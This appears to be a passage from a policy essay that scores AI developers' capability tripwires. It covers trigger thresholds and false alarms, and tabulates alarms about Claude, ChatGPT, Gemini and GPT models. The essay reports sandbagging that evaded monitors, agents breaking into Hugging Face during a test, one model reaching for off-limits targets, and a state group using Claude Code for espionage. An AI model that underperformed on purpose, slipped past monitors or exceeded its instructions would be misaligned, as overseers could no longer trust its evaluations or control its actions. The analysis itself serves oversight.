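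In the 40-model example, the tripwire misses two of six harmful models (33%) and has a false-alarm rate of 18%. With equal weights, its loss is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for always or never raising an alarm, so it is useful. When misses are weighted nine times as heavily as false alarms (θ = 0.9), its loss is 0.32, while always raising an alarm has a loss of 0.1. The tripwire stops being useful when misses are weighted about 2.5 times as heavily as false alarms.

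The nine-to-one weighting applies to error rates. Because there are only six harmful models and 34 harmless ones, each miss raises the miss rate much more than each false alarm raises the false-alarm rate, so the weighting makes one missed model as bad as 51 false alarms. If one miss were instead as bad as nine false alarms, the tripwire's two misses and six false alarms would together be as bad as 24 false alarms. Always raising the alarm would be as bad as 34 false alarms and never raising it as bad as 54, so the tripwire would be the best of the three.

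Counting costs per model makes it easier to compare trigger levels. Suppose that moving the trigger in the example changes the results like this.

| Trigger level | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss equals 3 false alarms | If 7 | If 15 | If 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 1 | **10** | 22 | 46 | 91 |
| Current | 2 | 6 | 12 | **20** | 36 | 66 |
| Low | 1 | 15 | 18 | 22 | **30** | 45 |
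| Always alarm | 0 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | **34** |

Each trigger level is best under some view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Two people who agree on every number in the first three columns can still want different triggers, because one thinks a miss is as bad as seven false alarms and the other thinks it is as bad as 15. If a developer published its ratio, others could check whether its trigger fits its own values.

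Past results can be a misleading basis for setting the trigger if safeguards prevented some of the harm. If safeguards prevent 80% of the harm after alarms in the 40-model example, the loss at equal weights rises from 0.25 to 0.48, barely below the loss from ignoring the tripwire. A developer relying on these results might drop the tripwire because its safeguards had worked.

### Starting from the harm

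In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues start from how much extra harm society will tolerate. If society can agree on that amount, one can work backwards through their formula for expected harm to find the capability at which a developer should act.

The earlier figures of 1,000 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and $5 million of harm per success give an expected harm of $50 million a year. If the limit on additional harm is $20 million a year, the trigger belongs where a model would raise the success rate by 0.4 percentage points, to 1.4%, because each point adds $50 million. If the attackers who can get the model make only ten attempts a year, it could raise their success rate by 40 points before reaching the same limit. The method therefore sets a much lower trigger for a model that anyone can download than for one with a few vetted users. It also allows differently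 worded triggers to be compared by the expected harm each corresponds to.

The numbers are hard to find. Attackers don't report their attempts, and the number of attempts will probably change when the model makes success easier. If the success rate and the number of attempts both double, the expected harm rises by $150 million, compared with $50 million if only the success rate doubles. The same attackers can also use several models, so adding up each model's expected harm would count some of it more than once. And the expected harm is the same for ten attacks of $5 million each as for a one-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion catastrophe, although many people would pay more to avoid the catastrophe.

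For rare disasters, the errors in the three factors multiply. If each factor could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 27 times too high or too low. The method is more promising for common crimes such as fraud than for biological attacks, because police and insurers have some idea of how often fraud is attempted and how much money is lost.

### The case against low triggers

The cost rule and a heavy weight on misses both support setting the trigger low. The objection is that false alarms do more damage than these calculations assume.

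Some of the cost is computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, adds about 20% to the computing needed. On $5 billion of computing, that would come to $1 billion, the full amount assumed above. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and held back its largest planned run. It accepts that its new requirements slow its releases, and says that a further pause in September had "a real competitive cost".

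Delay also harms people who would have benefited from the model. OpenAI cites medical research and defence against cyberattacks as reasons to keep building. If restricting a harmless model loses $5 billion of such benefits in addition to the $1 billion spent on safeguards, the threshold in the biological example rises from 2% to 12%. It rises further if a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, because the first developer's precautions then avert little harm. Google takes this into account when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company relies on it, each can cite the others' lack of safeguards and none adds its own.

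The last objection is that people stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms. US tornado warnings are a good test of this, because about three-quarters are false alarms and researchers can see what people do next. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas with different false-alarm ratios, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than a similar tornado elsewhere. They also found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties by about the same amount, so forecasters could not save lives just by issuing more warnings.

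Later surveys disagree about whether the effect exists and what causes it. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but that people's impression of the false-alarm ratio was unrelated to the actual ratio. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the actual ratio did not predict whether people protected themselves. People who believed there were more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to act. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, which matter more than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ in ways their analysis missed. The surveys depend on people reporting their own behaviour accurately.

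LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) avoided both problems with an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice. This suggests that a developer could easily improve AI alarms by publishing how likely it thinks the model is to have the capability.

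AI alarms could lose less trust than tornado warnings because their main audience is officials, security teams and other developers, who can read the evidence behind an alarm. But they could also lose more, because an AI alarm may stay open for years, whereas a resident knows within an hour or so whether a tornado came. People may treat an AI alarm as false long before its window closes. Even a correct alarm could then damage the credibility of the next one, and raising the trigger level would not prevent that.

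### Raise the alarm first, then test

A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by using two triggers. The first is set low and sets off a precautionary alarm and temporary safeguards. The second is a slower, more thorough test, which the developer uses to decide whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI followed this pattern with Astra. On 7 August, the day of the precautionary alarm, it extended its new monitoring to all of the model's work with tools, and it confirmed the alarm 25 days later.

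Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability. A quick check flags 99% of the models that have it and 50% of those that don't. A thorough test takes a month and flags 90% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't. Assume the two tests' errors are independent.

| Policy | Dangerous models kept under safeguards | Harmless models kept under safeguards | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
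| Quick check only | 99 | 450 | 18% |
| Thorough test only | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Quick check, then thorough test | 89 | 45 | 66% |

Compared with the thorough test alone, using both tests cuts the number of harmless models under long-term safeguards in half and misses only one more dangerous model. It also reduces the number of models that need the expensive, thorough test from 1,000 to 549.

Using both tests helps more in the first month, because 99 of the 100 dangerous models have safeguards from the start. With the thorough test alone, none of them have safeguards until the results arrive. The total burden over a year is almost the same, at about 2,020 model-months under safeguards with both tests, compared with 1,980 for the thorough test alone.

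The benefit shrinks if the same flaw affects both tests. A model may pass both because it has memorised the answers, or fail both because it deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the risks it is still researching. The danger is greater when the second test is used to lift an alarm than to raise one, because a poor result then benefits the model or its developer. The second test should therefore use different tasks and, preferably, different testers.

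A precautionary alarm can also become permanent by default, because it is often impossible to prove that a model lacks an ability. Karnofsky's limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run, offers a stopping point. When it raises the alarm, the developer could announce which test it will use, what result would lift the safeguards and when it will decide. If the result is unclear on that date, the cost rule suggests keeping the safeguards while the probability is above the threshold, which was 2% in the biological example.

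The scorer should record a lifted alarm as a false alarm about capability, even though the developer did nothing wrong by raising it. This kind of false alarm takes weeks to settle instead of years. A developer whose precautionary alarms are never lifted may have excellent judgement, or may have set a low trigger and chosen a second test that no model can fail.

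## The tripwires that have fired since 2025, scored

Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each announced that one of their models had crossed a tripwire or might have. Every alarm in the table began as a precaution. In just one case, the developer has since declared that the model has the capability. Ages are counted to 4 December 2026. "None known" means no severe harm has come to light.

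| Model and tripwire | Date of alarm | Precautionary? | Age in months | Capability | Uplift | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons of mass destruction (Anthropic, ASL-3) | 22 May 2025 | Yes | 18.4 | Unsettled | Trial inconclusive | None known |
| ChatGPT agent, High in biology (OpenAI) | 17 July 2025 | Yes | 16.6 | Unsettled | Expert opinion only | None known |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, weapons of mass destruction (Google) | August 2025 | Yes | 16 | Google withdrew the alarm | Ruled out with the capability | Ruled out with the capability |
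| GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Yes | 10.0 | Unsettled for this model | Not measured | Disputed |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cyber (OpenAI) | 7 August 2026 | Until 1 September | 3.9 | Confirmed by OpenAI | Not measured | None known |
| Claude Opus 5.5, CB-1 (Anthropic) | 22 September 2026 | Yes | 2.4 | Unsettled | Unsettled | None known |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, CB-1 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | Yes | About 2 | Unsettled | Unsettled | None known |

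ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, is a set of safeguards, and Opus 4 was the first released model to which Anthropic applied them. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement to 22 May. CB-1 is Anthropic's current name for the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. The 2025 trigger was nearly the same but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The table is not a complete list, since other developers may have raised alarms too.

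### What lies behind the entries

The biological alarms about Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent remain unresolved after more than 16 months. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the new safeguards before determining whether the model needed them, and kept the option of removing them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold.

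Scoring these tripwires is difficult partly because they are defined by a model's ability to help people, and testers can hardly confirm that ability without measuring uplift. The trial of 153 novices included Opus 4 but was too small to settle the matter. Anthropic had also run its own trials on acquiring biological weapons, described in its *System card* (2025), and could not rule out uplift. But those trials helped trigger the alarm, so a scorer shouldn't count them again as confirmation.

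The evidence on ChatGPT agent in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, picked ten very hard literature-search questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3, but it scored below the median expert on questions about fixing laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts judged that it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set a semi-experienced user back by months. OpenAI raised the alarm because small improvements had been accumulating in models that were already close to the threshold.

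Google is the only one of the three to have withdrawn an alarm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. After further analysis, Google concluded that the model had not. Google made this judgment itself, and it had revised its framework in September 2025 to put more weight on expected harm. A scorer would want to confirm that the analysis used the definition in force on the day of the alarm.

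OpenAI's alarm about GPT-5.3-Codex was a close call. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model must pass three tests before the company considers it for High:

- finding and exploiting flaws in professional-level security challenges
- attacking a simulated network from start to finish
- exploiting flaws in web applications consistently.

OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with the web-application test. It scored 87% on that test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the High alarm might have come one model earlier.

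OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a stronger claim than the system card. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High, while the company's announcement did not claim definitive evidence. The scorer should follow the company's documents. Otherwise, a social media post could cause a precautionary alarm to be scored as confirmed on the day it was raised.

The Astra alarm is the only one whose developer has confirmed the capability, though outside support is limited, as described earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the finding when the model came out on 3 September.

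The table omits a lower-level warning that Google issued about cyberattacks. By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold, which is below its critical level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro later reached it too, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to a Google model card that ConductAtlas quotes. None of the four reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google never declared that a model might have crossed the critical level, so the warning does not count as an alarm. As a forecast that a model would cross that level, it came at least three models too early.

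### Results at 6, 12 and 24 months

The alarms for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 repeat the one Anthropic first raised about Opus 4, so five separate alarms remain. The withdrawn alarm counts as false from the start. The table gives the lowest and highest number of the five that can still prove true.

| Evidence required | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the model that set off the alarm | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 4 |
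| Capability, with later models counted | 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Uplift | 0 or 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Severe harm | 0 or 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Any real damage, with later models counted | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 4 |

In the rows that include later models, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 counts as confirmation of the High alarm about GPT-5.3-Codex. This choice needs defending and is discussed below.

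Under the strictest capability rule, all five alarms can already be scored with a six-month window, and only the Astra alarm is true. Google withdrew the Deep Think alarm, and the other three windows closed without a finding. With a 12-month window, the GPT-5.3-Codex alarm stays open until 5 February 2027. With a 24-month window, the Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent alarms are also open, until May and July 2027 respectively. Counting only closed windows, to avoid favouring early confirmations, gives zero out of four at six months, and one out of five once Astra's six-month window closes on 7 February 2027.

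At six months, four alarms count as false at the capability level, but only the Deep Think alarm has any evidence against it. The other three lapsed because nobody ran a test that could have confirmed them. The scorer should list refuted and lapsed alarms separately, because a developer can turn a lapsed alarm into a refuted or confirmed one by paying for a better test.

Five alarms are too few for a percentage. If one in five is true, the 95% interval for the underlying precision runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The lack of severe harm is equally uninformative. Using the earlier formula for alarms with no confirmations, and treating the withdrawn alarm as settled, the highest plausible precision depends on how long harms usually take to confirm:

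| Assumed mean delay | Highest plausible precision for severe harm |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 59% |
| 18 months | 65% |
| 36 months | 76% |

So a critic can't infer from the lack of recorded harm that most of these alarms were false, even if safeguards prevented no harm. Recall for severe harm is undefined because the record contains no such harms, which makes the denominator zero. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated either, because nobody has published an agreed list of models that were tested and found harmless.

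### Eighteen alarms or five

Counting every model separately gives at least 18 alarms. Eight are Anthropic's:

- Opus 4 in 2025
- Mythos Preview, which had probably crossed CB-1 according to *Section 2*, a summary of its system card
- Mythos 5, which Anthropic treated as CB-1
- Opus 5, which Anthropic put at the same level
- Mythos 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

OpenAI has rated at least five models High in biology: first ChatGPT agent, then GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex (which it treated like GPT-5), GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. It has also rated three models High in cyber: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's Critical rating and Google's Deep Think alarm are the last two of the 18.

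| How alarms are counted | Total | Capability confirmed | Withdrawn | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 18 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| First alarm for each tripwire | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Merging makes the record look better here, because most of the repeats are unresolved biological alarms. It could as easily make the record look worse. Suppose a larger trial showed next year that even Opus 4 gave novices significant help, and that Anthropic's later models on the list are at least as good. That one trial would confirm all eight of Anthropic's alarms, raising the unmerged count from one in 18 to nine in 18 and the merged count from one in five to two in five.

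The formula for correlated cases supports merging. With the same correlation of 0.9 between models in a line, the 18 alarms carry about as much information as 5.3 independent ones.

A scorer also can't identify alarms just by looking for safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, but Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 gave unskilled attackers limited help, and it is not among the 18.

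### Silences that could become misses

To measure recall later, the scorer needs a record of decisions not to raise an alarm. The most doubtful of these concern CB-2, Anthropic's higher threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos 5 below this threshold, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

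Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 after expert testers found that the models had few original ideas and made scientific errors that non-specialists missed. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the decision depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. It knew of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from May 2026. If evidence later shows that one of these models was above CB-2, the scorer should record a miss, whether or not anyone was harmed.

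Anthropic has not reported that its tripwire for automated AI research has fired, and outsiders can check this more easily because the company gave a number. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved, 29.2 points below the 85% the company expects from a model able to replace its research staff. Anthropic could still have chosen the wrong test.

When a tripwire doesn't fire, that may become less reliable evidence that a capability is absent as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform on tests, could do so without the monitors detecting it. The results contain no sign that Astra does this unprompted, but a future "below the threshold" result will deserve less confidence if the model could have produced it deliberately.

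### GTG-1002: a miss, or out of scope?

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a state-linked group, which it calls GTG-1002, using Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November. By its account, the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few.

Anthropic had no cyber tripwire that could have fired. As Anterola and colleagues document, Anthropic recognised in version 2.2 of its policy that models able to automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but it had not decided on a threshold or safeguards. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic still runs cyber tests, but its policy does not require safeguards at any particular test result.

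If the scorer counts only severe harm, the campaign is left out of the table, because a few intrusions fall far short of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With a lower bar for harm, the result depends on what is being scored. Anthropic had no tripwire for dangerous cyber capability, so the campaign is out of scope when scoring any particular tripwire. It is a miss when scoring Anthropic's whole policy, or tripwires as a way of protecting the public, because people wanted warning of that capability.

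Not counting harms that no tripwire covered would reward developers for having fewer tripwires, since a policy with none would have no misses. The scorer should therefore publish two recall figures, one for harms that a tripwire covered and one for all harms.

Grouping by developer would produce a worse error. Anthropic raised its alarm about Opus 4 in May 2025 and the espionage came to light four months later, so a careless scorer could record a true alarm even though the alarm concerned weapons of mass destruction, not espionage.

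It is also unclear whether another developer's tripwire would have caught the danger. In the month that Anthropic disclosed the campaign, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High and predicted that models would soon cross that threshold. OpenAI judged that this happened within three months. Either the model the spies used was also below High and skilled people made up the difference, or it would have set off OpenAI's alarm. Finding out which would require running OpenAI's three tests on it. Google's cyber warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro came before the campaign, but it concerned Google's model, not the one the spies used, and stopped short of an alarm.

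### Hugging Face: harm without a misuser

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, 165 days after the High alarm about GPT-5.3-Codex, so both the attack and its attribution fall inside a six-month window.

OpenAI's High cyber tripwire covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating an attack from start to finish on a reasonably hardened target. This definition concerns what the model can do and does not require a malicious customer. A real break-in by agents is good evidence of such an ability, and better evidence than a break-in on a simulated network, where nobody is defending the target. The incident therefore supports the tripwire at the capability level, at least for the model the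 agents were running on. It is weaker support in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, unless someone shows that it could have done the same. This is why the results table's rows that count later models are more favourable than the strict row.

The incident is weaker evidence for the forecast of harm behind the tripwire. OpenAI's safeguards for High capability aim to impede "threat actors", meaning people who misuse the model, and nobody misused it here. Damage by an unsupervised agent also requires a tendency to exceed its instructions, which the High tests don't measure. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the same test and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs. Astra, although more capable, never tried. Harm of this kind could therefore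 become rarer as capability grows, and a scorer who used it to judge a misuse tripwire would be measuring how well models follow instructions as well as how capable they are.

The obligations attached to the tripwire did not fit the case either. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for High capability, and also during development for Critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the production safeguards were off as part of the test. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes they would have prevented the attack. If so, the High tripwire led to safeguards that would have worked, but it required them only for deployment, and the incident happened during a test.

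The best entry is capability confirmed for later models, with the harm listed separately as unauthorised action by a model. The harm should count as confirmed for the misuse tripwire only if the scorer had announced beforehand that damage from any source would qualify. OpenAI has since made the same distinction. For Astra, it requires protection against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, during development and after release.

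The same incident may be a miss for the Critical tripwire. The harm came 27 days before OpenAI's first Critical alarm, so it counts as a miss if the model behind the break-in already met the Critical definition. OpenAI has stated that Astra, the model that set off the alarm on 7 August, was not involved, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the incident and the evidence about Astra as separate developments. This doesn't establish whether an earlier model should have set off the alarm. Outsiders could check by testing the July model against the Critical definition.

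If minor harms are included and the High alarm covered the models involved, the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins both count as harms that followed the alarm. Recall would then be two out of two for harms within scope, or two out of three with GTG-1002 added. These figures include only the cases that became known. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents in its own cyber tests, which led it in August to raise its estimate of the risk from unintended model behaviour from very low to low. Like GTG-1002, those incidents would count as harms that no tripwire covered.

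### Two models, one rating

In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cyber. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared the same month, did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, a simulated company network. But it triggered no cyber tripwire, because Anthropic had dropped its cyber category two months earlier. Mythos Preview's CB-1 rating was for chemical and biological weapons, not cyber.

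The first version of Mythos Preview completed three attacks in ten attempts, which is the right number for a comparison in April. The often-quoted six in ten comes from a later checkpoint, a version saved after further training.

Neither figure is precise. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. If both checkpoints were equally good, the later one would still come out at least three successes ahead about 13% of the time. An attack with many steps also magnifies small differences. If we multiply the chances of each step, as Anterola and colleagues do for attack chains, a model that completes all 32 steps 30% of the time succeeds at the average step about 96.3% of the time, and one that completes them 60% of the time succeeds about 98.4% of the time. These results support the claim that the two developers'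 models were in the same class, but they hardly support ranking one above the other.

OpenAI will have a false alarm on its record if both models turn out to be harmless, and a true alarm if both lead to serious attacks. Anthropic has no cyber tripwire, so its record will be empty in either case, unless the scorer counts harms that no tripwire covered. A reader who mistook that empty record for a clean one would conclude that Anthropic had judged better.

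Anthropic restricts cyber use of its strongest models. It offers Mythos 5.1 only through trusted access programmes and Claude Security, and sells the same model to the public as Fable 5.1 with more safeguards. Its defenders could argue that safeguards matter more than labels, but without a declared threshold, nobody can tell whether these measures came at the right time, or what result would have obliged the company to take them.

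Equally capable models can also correctly receive different ratings if the tripwires measure different things. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm from a model by an exposure factor, set at one for public access, lower for restricted access and potentially higher for published weights. If a model would add $100 million of harm a year with public access, it would add $10 million with restricted access at a factor of 0.1. Only the public model would then cross a $50 million threshold. That reasoning would apply to Google's tripwire, which refers to expected harm, but it can't explain a difference under OpenAI's High wording, which refers only to what the model can do.

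The remedy is to apply each published tripwire to every developer's models and record the result next to the developer's own declaration. Mythos Preview would probably meet OpenAI's definition of High, which would count as an alarm that its developer never raised. Anterola and colleagues think a common threshold is feasible at this level, because OpenAI's High and Google's critical level describe roughly the same harm. Astra's alarm would be harder to compare, because neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.
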